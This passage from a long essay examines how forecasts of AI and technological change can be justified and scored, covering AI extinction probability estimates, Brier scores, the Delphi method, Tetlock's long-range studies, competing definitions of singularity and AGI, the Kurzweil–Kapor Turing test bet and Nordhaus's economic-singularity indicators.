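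Narayanan and Kapoor know of only three ways a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic of a probability. The first is to use a reference class, a set of similar past cases, as car insurers do when they estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of comparable drivers. The second is to calculate the probability from a theory that both sides accept. Scientists can combine these two methods for asteroid impacts. They can extrapolate the frequency of large impacts from the thousands of small ones they have recorded, and use physics to estimate how large an asteroid would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. The third is to offer a subjective probability, based on the forecaster's own judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this merely spares the forecaster from explaining the estimate, which still needs a reference class or a theory behind it.

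Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of the chance of extinction from AI rest only on subjective judgement. Forecasters have tried the extinction of animal species and the industrial revolution as reference classes, but neither shows how likely people are to build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Subjective estimates also differ widely. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, while the median forecasting specialist put it at 0.38 percent. Participants debated for months and were offered money for changing minds, but few changed their views.

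Narayanan and Kapoor add that a good record on other questions would not show whom to trust, because mistakes about rare events barely change ordinary scores. They imagine two forecasters answering questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both know every probability exactly, but one never gives a probability below 1 percent. The logarithmic rule scores forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Under this rule, the two forecasters' average scores differ by roughly 0.01², so detecting the difference would take roughly 1/0.01⁴, or a hundred million, forecasts.

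That number is so high partly because the two forecasters answer different sets of questions, and luck affects their scores far more than the difference in skill does. About 100,000 questions would be enough if they answered the same ones, and about a thousand if every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1 percent. So people can detect an exaggerated fear of rare events if they have plenty of comparable events to check. The main obstacle to checking forecasts of extinction is still the lack of such a reference class.

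### Replies to the reference-class objection

The podcast Doom Debates, in *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), accused Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding Bayesian reasoning. On the Bayesian view, a probability is a degree of belief, so anyone can assign one to a unique event and revise it as evidence comes in. That is true, and Narayanan and Kapoor say they do not object to such probabilities in principle. But Bayes's rule does not determine what probability to start with. Suppose the two median forecasters in the tournament saw new evidence that was twice as likely if AI was going to cause extinction as if it was not. Their estimates would rise to about 5.8 and 0.76 percent, still almost eight times apart. They would need a good deal of strong evidence to reach similar estimates.

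Hickman (2024), a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, gave a more practical reply. *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* defended probabilities as a complement to scenario planning and as a way to hold forecasters accountable for their claims about AI progress. This accountability works for events that happen soon enough to check. Narayanan and Kapoor accept the use of probabilities there, and they support forecasts of AI milestones, on which a forecaster can build a track record.

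One reader who commented on the essay pointed out that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary or, as they also claimed, that it would make matters worse. This is a fair criticism. Their advice to choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible does not settle what to do if the risk is large.

The other reader asked what forecasters should assume about human action when they estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. An astronomer can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact by assuming that nobody tries to deflect it. AI has no obvious "do nothing" case, since it exists only if people build it, and making it controllable is part of making it a useful product. Popper's preference for conditional predictions is helpful here, because a government choosing between two policies needs to know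 the risk under each, which a single overall probability does not provide.

Someone can doubt these probabilities and still expect a lot from AI. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI a transformative technology and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and they want to measure progress towards it with long, open-ended tasks. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents produced. They also expect the pace of social transformation to be limited more by how quickly people and organisations change than by AI's capabilities.

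That last expectation is itself a long-range forecast, and it has a rough reference class. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet. Earlier technologies of this kind took decades to transform the economy, according to the historical work that Sarma and colleagues cite. People who expect faster change reply that electricity could not help anyone install it, whereas a sufficiently capable AI system might work out how to fit itself into an organisation. The record of the older technologies cannot settle whether AI belongs in the same class.

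## The argument that forecasting is an inexact science with its own standards

Doctors and engineers make useful predictions without strict laws to derive them from. Olaf Helmer and Nicholas Rescher, who worked at RAND, argued in *On the Epistemology of the Inexact Sciences* (1959) that forecasters can do the same and still be scientific. RAND's 1960 edition of the paper counts engineering, medicine and most of the social sciences as inexact. Such fields share the aim of explaining and predicting objectively, but Helmer and Rescher thought these fields needed their own methods.

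### Prediction without strict laws

Helmer and Rescher were arguing against the view that a prediction must have the same logical form as an explanation. Hempel (1962), in *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*, set out the strict version, in which a scientist deduces an event from general laws together with particular facts. An astronomer can explain the last eclipse and predict the next one in exactly this way. (Hempel also allowed a looser, inductive form of both.)

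In the inexact sciences, people can often predict an event without being able to explain it, or explain one they could not have predicted. A doctor may know from experience, without knowing why, that a patient will probably recover. A historian may explain a revolution using private letters that no forecaster could have read beforehand. If prediction does not depend on explanation, Modis asks too much when he requires a natural law behind every forecast.

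Helmer and Rescher proposed that forecasters rely on "quasi-laws", generalisations that usually hold and allow exceptions as long as each one can be explained. For example, electronic devices usually get cheaper as manufacturers gain experience, and a fire at a large factory that pushed prices up for a year would not discredit the rule. According to Aligica and Herritt (2009), in *Epistemology, Social Technology, and Expert Judgement*, Helmer held that forecasters could treat quasi-laws just as physicists treat natural laws. The philosopher Marc Lange similarly argues in *Who's Afraid of Ceteris-Paribus Laws?* that the qualification "other things being equal" does not make a law hopelessly vague.

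Allowing exceptions to a forecast can make it empty if the forecaster chooses them afterwards. If any slowdown in computing counts as an exception to Kurzweil's trend, no slowdown can count as evidence against it. A forecaster can avoid this by listing the acceptable exceptions in advance.

Helmer and Rescher also accepted expert judgement as evidence, because experts know a great deal that they cannot put into a formula. But they wanted the expert to have a record of good calibration, in place of a law to support the forecast.

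### The Delphi method

RAND had been developing a systematic way to collect expert opinion since the late 1940s, and Helmer and Rescher's paper gave it a philosophical defence. Its inventors named it Delphi, half in jest, after the Greek oracle. Dalkey and Helmer, in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, described a series of questionnaires with "controlled opinion feedback" between them. A typical study goes like this:

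1. Researchers choose a panel of experts and do not tell them who else is on it, so that nobody defers to a famous colleague.
2. Each expert answers a questionnaire, perhaps by naming the year when a technology will arrive.
3. The researchers tell the panel which range contains the middle half of the answers.
4. Experts outside that range defend or change their answers, and the researchers circulate the reasons without names.
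5. The panel answers again. After a few rounds, the researchers usually take the middle answer as the group's forecast.

*Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) allows researchers to give some experts more weight than others. The experts' past accuracy would be an obvious basis for the weights, but the basic procedure does not require anyone to check it.

Without that check, a Delphi study shows what experts agree on, but not whether they are right. The method can also produce some of the agreement. Only people with unusual answers have to justify themselves, so a dissenter can save effort by moving towards the majority. The feedback doesn't reliably remove bad ideas either. In Gordon and Helmer's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, a large Delphi study that RAND published in 1964, one panellist predicted that armies would control gravity and lift enemy troops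 off the ground. Gordon and Helmer were surprised that the other experts let this pass. Bauman's *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* adds that the study forecast a world population of 8 billion by 2100, a figure the world had nearly reached when Bauman wrote.

RAND's researchers disagreed about the Delphi method. Brown (1968), in *Delphi Process*, reported that six experiments had indicated it might be useful in military, educational and business planning. Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, called conventional Delphi "unreliable and scientifically unvalidated" and urged people to stop using it until experiments had established its principles. Sackman had a strong case by Helmer and Rescher's own standard, because they had justified expert judgement by its track record, which agreement among experts does not establish.

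### Scoring probabilities

Forecasting tournaments build up such a record. The organisers write questions with fixed dates and resolution criteria, forecasters answer with probabilities, and the organisers compare the answers with what happens. Many use the Brier score, which for a single question is

(f − x)²

where f is the forecaster's probability, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. Someone who always answers 50 percent always scores 0.25.

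Suppose two forecasters, Anna and Ben, answer three questions about the next ten years.

| Event | Happened? | Anna's forecast | Anna's score | Ben's forecast | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery prices halve | Yes | 90% | 0.01 | 70% | 0.09 |
| A commercial fusion plant opens | No | 90% | 0.81 | 60% | 0.36 |
| Ten cities have driverless taxis | Yes | 90% | 0.01 | 70% | 0.09 |
| Average | | | 0.28 | | 0.18 |

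Both thought that all three events would probably happen, so both were right twice and wrong once. Ben scores better because Anna was nearly certain the fusion plant would open. She does slightly worse than someone who answered 50 percent every time. If the plant had opened, Anna would have averaged 0.01 and Ben 0.11. Since a single event can reverse their ranking, we can learn very little from three questions about who is the better forecaster.

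The Brier score also gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If an event's true probability is p, a forecaster who states f can expect a score of

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The forecaster cannot change p(1 − p), which comes from the uncertainty of the event. The other term is zero only when f equals p, so setting f above or below p makes the expected score worse.

A forecaster may score well only because the questions were easy. Anyone can get a nearly perfect score by predicting that Iceland will not build nuclear weapons. Researchers therefore measure skill by comparing forecasters' scores with the score of a simple rule, such as always predicting no change.

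### Forecasts up to 25 years ahead

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, made this comparison for forecasts that had taken up to 25 years to resolve. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for testing political experts, had collected them from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated how likely each of about twenty countries was to test a nuclear weapon and declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions. Four people in the 1988 group and eleven in the 1997 group specialised in nuclear weapons, and nine in the 1997 group specialised in border disputes. The others were highly educated generalists.

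The table gives average Brier scores. The "actual frequency" rule assigns every country the same probability, equal to the percentage of cases in which the event happened, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Subject and period | Always "no change" | Actual frequency | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
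| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Over 25 years, the nuclear specialists gave an average probability of 72 percent to the cases that happened and 9 percent to those that did not. The generalists gave 52 and 13 percent. On borders, both groups beat the simple rules, but the specialists did no better than the generalists.

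In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), a reply to commentators, Tetlock and colleagues measured how well the forecasters ranked the cases. In randomly chosen pairs of specialists' forecasts, one for a country that went nuclear and one for a country that did not, the forecast was higher for the country that went nuclear about 98 percent of the time at 5 years and 97 percent at 25. For generalists, the figure fell from 93 to 89 percent. In forecasts about borders, it fell from about 86 to 75 percent for both groups.

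The political scientist Daniel Treisman suggested an explanation that Tetlock and colleagues found convincing. A country that wants a bomb has to go through well-known technical steps that specialists can watch for, whereas borders change for many unrelated reasons. By the same reasoning, the spread of a known technology should be easier to forecast than the arrival of one that nobody yet knows how to build, though the study offers direct evidence only on the former.

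Even that evidence is thin. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers in the period. The statistical tests treat 126 combinations of country, survey year and time span as separate cases, but many of them share an outcome, so they contain much less information than 126 independent cases would. Tetlock and colleagues picked slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a chance, and they acknowledged that the questions were easy and the period was calm.

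The specialists' scores also depended on there being no nuclear war. In 1997 they put the chance of one within ten years at 5 percent, while the generalists put it at 13 percent. If war had broken out by 2007, the specialists would have averaged a poor 0.85 on the nuclear war questions, worse than the generalists' 0.73.

### Whether looser standards let forecasts escape refutation

The main objection to treating forecasting as an inexact science is that forecasters never have to admit failure. If an event given a 90 percent chance does not happen, the forecaster can always reply that the forecast allowed a 10 percent chance of that outcome.

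Tetlock and colleagues found a similar problem in the debate about forecasting itself. They concluded that neither side's position was falsifiable as it stood, because optimists can blame failures on untrained forecasters or badly chosen subjects, and sceptics can dismiss successes as luck. They proposed that both sides state in advance what they expect a study to find. In their example, sceptics predict that expertise has no effect beyond five years, with a standard deviation of 0.1 on the usual scale of effect sizes. Optimists predict an effect of 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.15.

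The nuclear specialists' advantage was 0.4. If both predictions follow a bell curve, that result is about 800 times as likely under the optimists' prediction as under the sceptics'. The border specialists did very slightly worse than the generalists, which would favour the sceptics by about six to one. The choice of subject therefore largely determines which side the result favours. These example predictions were also written after the results were known, so only a new study could test them fairly. The paper suggests letting each side nominate questions that it expects the other to find difficult.

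Defenders of scoring can reply that it is much stricter than what most experts do. No one can mark an expert wrong for saying that a technology "could transform medicine in the coming decades." Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* found that imprecise wording often makes old long-range forecasts hard to judge. The article cites a more useful forecast from 1980, that world population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000.

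Scoring also makes it harder for a forecaster to blame repeated misses on bad luck. Suppose someone gives each of twenty unrelated events a 90 percent chance, and only ten happen. If the probabilities were right, a result that bad would occur less than once in 100,000 times. The ten misses together discredit the forecaster, even though one alone would not. Scoring is a reasonable substitute for refutation when there are many forecasts, but it helps little with a single prediction, such as a Singularity in 2045.

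### Waiting thirty years for a score

Even for people who make many forecasts, it takes a long time for scores to distinguish better forecasters from worse ones. Suppose each event in a series has a 50 percent chance of happening, and one forecaster always says 50 percent while another always says 60 percent. The better forecaster's expected advantage is only 0.01 per question, while luck typically moves the difference between their scores by 0.1 on each question. It takes about 400 independent questions for the advantage to reach twice its standard error. If the second forecaster were wrong by 30 percentage points instead of 10, it would take about 45.

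A forecaster who answers weekly questions could find out within a few years how accurate their forecasts are, but one who starts on 30-year questions at 35 gets the first score at 65, too late to learn much from it. Asking 400 questions at once does not solve the problem, because the answers would not be independent. A world war or a breakthrough in AI could change half of them together. Open Philanthropy points out that an agency may also stop reliably measuring the forecast quantity before the forecast comes due.

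Some tournaments cover even longer periods. For *Forecasting Our World in Data*, the forecasting site Metaculus recruited 20 professional forecasters to predict measures of technological and social progress over the next century. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Long-Term Forecasting* objected that long-range tournament forecasts "read more like opinion polls". That criticism is fair for now, since nobody can yet tell which forecasts are accurate. Good scores on short-range questions are some reason to trust a forecaster on long-range ones, though Sarma and colleagues note that the skill may not carry over.

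### Forecasts as preparation

People who have to act before a forecast can be scored may want to judge it by whether it helps them prepare. A description of forecasting work in the archive of the Institute for the Future, a research organisation that Helmer helped to found, attributes the difference between forecasting and scientific prediction to purpose rather than rigour. Scientists make predictions to test a model of the world, which is not the futures researcher's aim.

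RAND's 2026 study of AGI forecasts takes this approach. Sarma and colleagues advise planners to use forecasts to structure scenarios rather than as point estimates to optimise around. They compare this to defence planning, in which governments prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, because it is plausible and its consequences would be serious. Governments could likewise prepare for AGI arriving soon, arriving late or taking decades to change the economy, and look for measures that would be useful in each case. One measure Sarma and colleagues suggest is building up the expertise to evaluate AI systems.

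Like Popper, Tetlock and colleagues see more use in conditional forecasts than in unconditional ones. They think a policymaker would learn more from how sanctions affect Iran's chance of acquiring nuclear weapons than from the chance alone.

A scenario can be useful without being accurate. Hodges (1991) defended combat models similarly in *Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model*, saying that people could use them fruitfully although almost nobody had validated them. But Hodges admitted that there was no theory of how to use such models or interpret their results. Scenario planning has a similar weakness, because almost any alarming story can prompt some preparation. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that planners who think only about the consequences of being unprepared can justify nearly any amount of precaution.

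Planners need rough probabilities. A precaution that costs $1 million and would prevent $100 million of damage from a certain event is worth paying for, on average, if the event has more than a 1 percent chance of happening. Two planners who put the chance at 5 and 40 percent can agree to pay for it without settling their disagreement. But if their estimates were 0.38 and 3 percent, the median estimates of extinction from AI in the 2022 tournament, they would disagree about whether to pay, because only one estimate is above 1 percent.

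Scenarios are easier to check when planners decide in advance what evidence would change their plans. Sarma and colleagues suggest reconsidering the slower scenarios if AI systems can independently complete software projects that last several weeks, or if they automate more than half of AI research. But they warn against tying automatic responses to such thresholds, which are hard to specify in advance and which people dispute once a system seems to have crossed them. For example, people would have to agree on what counts as AI research and how to measure half of it before they could say whether AI has automated that much.

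## Whether the predicted event can be defined

People have to agree on what would count as the predicted event before they can score a forecast. Astronomers can define a total eclipse in one sentence, but the singularity is harder to define, partly because writers have used the word for several different events.

### Nine meanings of "singularity"

Sandberg found nine meanings in the literature:

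1. Technology and the economy grow exponentially or faster.
2. Better technology makes it quicker to develop still better technology.
3. Intelligent systems improve themselves, causing an intelligence explosion.
4. Somebody creates an intelligence greater than any human's.
5. The future becomes impossible to predict.
6. Society shifts to a new form of organisation, for example one in which AI succeeds humanity.
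7. Society becomes so complex and interconnected that it runs into a crisis.
8. Growth reaches the midpoint of an S-curve and begins to slow.
9. Progress in some field becomes infinite within a finite time, which hardly anyone thinks plausible.

Sandberg cites Kurzweil for the first meaning and Modis for the eighth. A claim that the singularity has arrived could therefore mean that change is still speeding up or that it has just begun to slow down.

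Most uses of the word "singularity" refer to accelerating growth, an intelligence explosion or a horizon beyond which nobody can predict. Any of these could occur without the others. Growth could accelerate because machines took over one routine job after another, while people still designed the machines. An intelligence explosion could happen inside a few data centres while the need for permits, factories and trained staff delayed change in the rest of the economy. Popper would say that society has always faced a prediction horizon, since nobody can foresee future discoveries. Superintelligent machines might even move that horizon further into the future, if they kept society to a stable plan.

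Kurzweil cannot mean a strict prediction horizon. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life decade by decade up to 2099, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010).

### Two dates from one survey

Forecasters who avoid the word "singularity" often ask when machines will match or outperform people. The answer depends heavily on how they word the question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey published in 2025 by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, asked AI researchers about two similar-sounding events. "High-level machine intelligence" is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and "full automation of labour" when machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply. The combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116.

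The survey took place in October 2023. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report in an earlier preprint that they collected the names of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022 and reached about 18,500 of them by email. They offered $50 for taking part and described the subject only vaguely, so that people with strong views on AI's future would not be especially likely to answer. Of those reached, 2,778 (15 percent) responded. To keep the survey short, they gave most questions to a random subset of respondents, so 1,714 people answered questions about tasks and 774 about occupations.

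Half of the respondents named the years by which they thought the event had a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of happening. The other half gave the chance that it would happen within certain periods, such as 10, 20 and 50 years. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50 percent.

That year may not be typical of what respondents expect. If half of them were sure the event would happen in 2030 and the other half were sure it would happen in 2100, the average would stay at 50 percent for seventy years. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends quoting a range instead. It combines the answers about tasks and occupations and gives a 20 percent chance that full automation will be feasible by 2048 and an 80 percent chance by 2103.

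The 69-year gap between the predicted dates for tasks and occupations is hard to justify. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, they could presumably do every job. In both questions, respondents were told to consider feasibility and not adoption, so the later date should not reflect the time needed for economic deployment, which Sarma and colleagues describe as a requirement for full automation alongside capability.

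Grace and colleagues suggest that some respondents may have thought about adoption anyway, or may have pictured physical work only when they read about occupations. The questions also differed in other ways. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about full automation, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may have made them more cautious. The researchers do not know which explanation is right, and the same gap of more than sixty years appeared in their 2016 and 2022 surveys.

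Even with the definition fixed, the format of the question changed the forecasts. People who named years put a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while people who gave probabilities for set periods put it 34 years away. The 2047 forecast combines these two results, which separately give 2040 and 2057.

Better definitions would not remove all the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about when advanced AI will arrive.

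### Minimal AGI and the Einstein Test

Loose definitions can also hide a disagreement. Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis, co-founders of Google DeepMind, both expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) soon, and their dates sound alike. Legg's provisional estimate is a 65% chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 (Digg, November 2026, *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*). A month earlier, Hassabis expected AGI in two to three years, which means 2028 or 2029 (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*).

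Legg and Hassabis are predicting different things. In an interview reported in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, Legg described minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. He expected full AGI three to six years later. Full AGI would cover the whole range of human thought, including exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories and symphonies. Hassabis's definition of AGI also requires the full range of human cognitive abilities. If minimal AGI arrived at the end of 2027, Legg's estimate would put full AGI between 2030 and 2033. Hassabis therefore appears to be more optimistic than Legg about full AGI by at least a year.

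Legg and Hassabis have each proposed a test. Legg would give a system all the typical human tasks, then give teams of people months to search for weaknesses, with full access to its inner workings. The result would depend on how hard they looked and which weaknesses they thought mattered. Hassabis's "Einstein Test" is more definite. Researchers would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. But a system could pass by being brilliant at physics and still be unable to manage an office. Most people could not pass, although they have general intelligence in the ordinary sense.

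### The Kurzweil–Kapor bet

Kurzweil has agreed to unusually detailed rules for one of his forecasts. He bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029, with $20,000 going to the winner's chosen charity. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the procedure, which the Long Now Foundation administers.

A committee of three will run the test. Kurzweil and Kapor, or people they send in their place, fill two seats and choose the third member. The committee appoints three judges and three human contestants whom the judges do not know. Each judge chats by text for two hours with each of the four contestants, the computer and the three people, which makes 24 hours of interviews per round. All four contestants may invent a life story.

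The computer must meet two conditions. At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human. The judges also rank the four contestants from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed the median ranks of two of the three people.

If the judges could not tell the computer from the people and ranked all four at random, the computer would meet the ranking condition in only about 56 percent of rounds. The rules call for at least three rounds but do not say how many the computer must pass. Over three rounds, it would have an 18 percent chance of meeting the condition every time and a 92 percent chance of meeting it at least once. The committee could therefore decide the bet by choosing how many passes to require.

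Even so, the test is far stricter than the ones computers have already passed. In 2014 the organisers of a competition announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed after persuading a third of the judges, in five-minute conversations, that it was human. Kurzweil tried it and found it lacking, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), and he expected a long period of dubious claims. Language models have since done much better. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), people chatted for five minutes with both a person and a model, and they took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time. A model questioned for two hours by a judge who is trying to expose it has many more chances to contradict itself or forget what it said.

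Success in those short tests does not settle the bet, which appears to still be open. Kurzweil wins if a computer passes under the agreed rules before the end of 2029. Otherwise, Kapor wins.

The bet between Kurzweil and Kapor may be settled without showing whether a machine has reached human-level intelligence, which is what they wanted to know, because a machine passes the test by seeming human. A computer that answered hard questions too quickly, or knew too much, would have to hide its abilities to pass. The two men partly allowed for this problem by agreeing that they can change the rules if these turn out to be unfair, impossible to carry out, or inconsistent with Turing's aim of identifying human-level intelligence. This protects the purpose of the bet, but it could also lead to a dispute over the rules in 2029.

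### Measuring an economic singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the economist William Nordhaus tried to define a singularity with figures that governments already collect. He placed it at the time when economic growth passes 20 percent a year.

Fast computers do not produce such growth by themselves, because an economy also needs labour, energy and materials. Their effect depends on how easily businesses can replace those inputs with computers and software, which Nordhaus calls information capital. Economists measure this ease of replacement with the elasticity of substitution. Suppose the price of information capital halves relative to wages. If the elasticity is 1.25, businesses use about 2.4 times as much of it for each worker, so they spend 19 percent more on it relative to wages, and its share of costs grows. If the elasticity is 0.8, they use only 1.7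 times as much and spend 13 percent less, so its share of costs shrinks and improving computers adds less and less to growth.

With an elasticity above 1, information capital ends up doing almost all the work. Since the economy uses it to produce more information capital, the growth rate of output approaches

g(t) = h + s·c·e^(ht)

where h is the yearly rate at which information capital improves, s is the share of output invested and c is a constant. Output therefore follows a double exponential, as in Kurzweil's model. It never becomes infinite, which means that any date for the singularity depends on where somebody draws the line.

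Nordhaus simulated an economy with a fixed number of workers, information capital that improved by 10 percent a year and an elasticity of 1.25. Growth rose sharply after about 70 years and passed 20 percent around the time capital owners were receiving 80 percent of all income. Nordhaus used the model to identify early signs of this acceleration, then checked for them in US data.

| Expected sign | What the data showed | Result |
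|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Close to 1 | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth speeding up | Peaked in the 1950s; 1.0 percent a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rising | Up nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | Fell slowly after 1960, then levelled off | Negative |
| Information capital a growing part of all capital | Rose from 1960 to 2012 | Positive |
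| Productivity accelerating outside the computer industries | No broad acceleration through 2014 | Negative |

The last test checked for mismeasurement. If official figures missed improvements in computers, the industries that used those computers should have shown unexplained gains.

Nordhaus extended the recent trend in a straight line for each of the two positive signs. If those trends continued, capital's share of income would reach 80 percent around 2100, give or take twenty years, and information capital would take more than a century to reach 80 percent of all capital. He concluded that the singularity was not near.

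More recent figures look similar. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (November 2026), in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, reported that output per hour rose over the year to the third quarter at a rate near the low end of its range for the past two years, so labour productivity was not accelerating. Nordhaus's 1.0 percent is not directly comparable because his measure also accounts for capital. But labour's share of income has kept falling. The International Business Times (December 2026), in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy*, put employees' pay and benefits at 49.6 percent of national income in the same quarter. The share for the full year is on course to be below half for the first time since records began in 1929.

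The remaining 50.4 percent includes some taxes and the earnings of the self-employed, so it is not all income from capital. Even if it were, it would take another 63 years to reach 80 percent at the rate of increase Nordhaus used.

A serious weakness of these calculations is that Nordhaus extrapolated straight-line trends to date an event that his own model describes as an acceleration. He also pointed out that there is no reason for the elasticity to stay constant. His indicators would probably show a gradual takeover by information capital decades in advance, but they would give much less warning if a new AI system suddenly made most workers easy to replace. There is good evidence that no economic singularity was under way by 2015, but weaker evidence that none will come before 2100.

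His threshold also may not match the event people have in mind. Guyana's economy grew by far more than 20 percent in 2022 because of new oil fields, and nobody considered that a singularity. Conversely, superintelligent machines could transform medicine and science for years before growth in national output came close to 20 percent, especially if they gave away much of what they produced.

### Precise rules and what they leave out

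Vague wording causes the opposite problem, because almost any outcome can count as success. In 2005 Kurzweil predicted that "by 2010 computers will disappear". The science journalist John Rennie, writing in IEEE Spectrum, granted that Kurzweil meant people would carry small computers in phones and other everyday objects. Read that way, the prediction was correct in 2010, but it was already correct in 2005, when many in his audience probably had such devices in their pockets. Kurzweil also defended a forecast about displays built into eyeglasses by noting that some existed and that he had never said they would be common.

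A recent survey shows how much detail it takes to avoid this. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which includes AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-range questions. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a publicly sold AI system that meets two conditions. It must outperform 90 percent of the professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks they do. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The institute fixed the professionals' standard at its 2025 level so that it will not rise if AI helps people improve.

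The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that AGI would exist by this definition before 2100 and, if so, expected it in 2050. The superforecasters' median year was 2047. Both years assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which matters when comparing them with other forecasts. The experts' overall chance of AGI by 2050 is only 40 percent, half of their 80 percent chance by 2100. Judging from their other answers, it would pass 50 percent in the late 2050s.

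The definition is precise, but a system could automate nearly all office work and still not meet it because it could not do one obscure profession, or because it cost six times as much as a person. No one plans to measure every occupation. AGI will count as having arrived when more than half of the panel agree that it has, so the panellists are partly forecasting their own future opinions.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) replaces the yes-or-no question of whether a system is AGI with a score. It compares AI systems with a well-educated adult on ten abilities, including reasoning, mathematics, vision and memory, each worth 10 percent. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent. A score lets people follow progress without arguing about a threshold, but the total depends on the weights. Both models got zero for storing long-term memories. A system that was perfect at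 everything else would score 90 percent even if it forgot by the next day what a colleague had taught it, and few employers would consider it 90 percent as useful as a human worker.

Forecasters can reduce the problem by giving dates for several criteria at once, such as a test of ability, the share of work that machines do, and economic growth. If the dates differ, readers can see which event each forecast is about. Kurzweil has partly done this by keeping his Turing test forecast for 2029 separate from his Singularity forecast for 2045. But he now predicts that in the Singularity people will expand their minds "millions-fold", and nobody has a scale for measuring that.

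## The milestone data used on both sides

Nobody can measure the pace of change in the world directly, so some forecasters look at how often major turning points occur. They reason that change must be accelerating if events as important as the invention of writing keep coming closer together. Kurzweil began his 2005 case for the Singularity with charts of this kind. Modis says the data came from two of his own articles, in which he had used the same dates to argue that change was about to slow down.

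### From 302 events to 28 milestones

Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, combined thirteen lists of major events, which together contained 302 dates. One was the astronomer Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, which fits the history of the universe into one year. Others came from the Encyclopaedia Britannica, the American Museum of Natural History and the Nobel prize-winning biochemist Paul Boyer. The thirteenth list was Modis's own.

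He plotted these in a histogram with wider time bins for earlier dates, choosing the widths so that each bin held one cluster of dates. He used the peak of each cluster as the date of what he called a "canonical" milestone. There are 28 of these, starting with the Big Bang. The last five, dated in years before 2000, are the Renaissance (539); the industrial revolution (223); modern physics, electricity and cars (100); DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy (50); and the Internet and the human genome (5).

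He then needed a number for how much each milestone had changed the world. He defined a milestone's importance as

importance = change introduced × time until the next milestone

and assumed that the 28, as the greatest events of all, were about equally important. If every milestone has the same importance I, and ΔTᵢ is the time between milestone i and the next one, then the change that milestone i introduced is

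ΔCᵢ = I / ΔTᵢ

With I set to 1, the industrial revolution scores 1/123, or about 0.008, because modern physics followed 123 years later. Modern physics scores 1/50, or 0.02.

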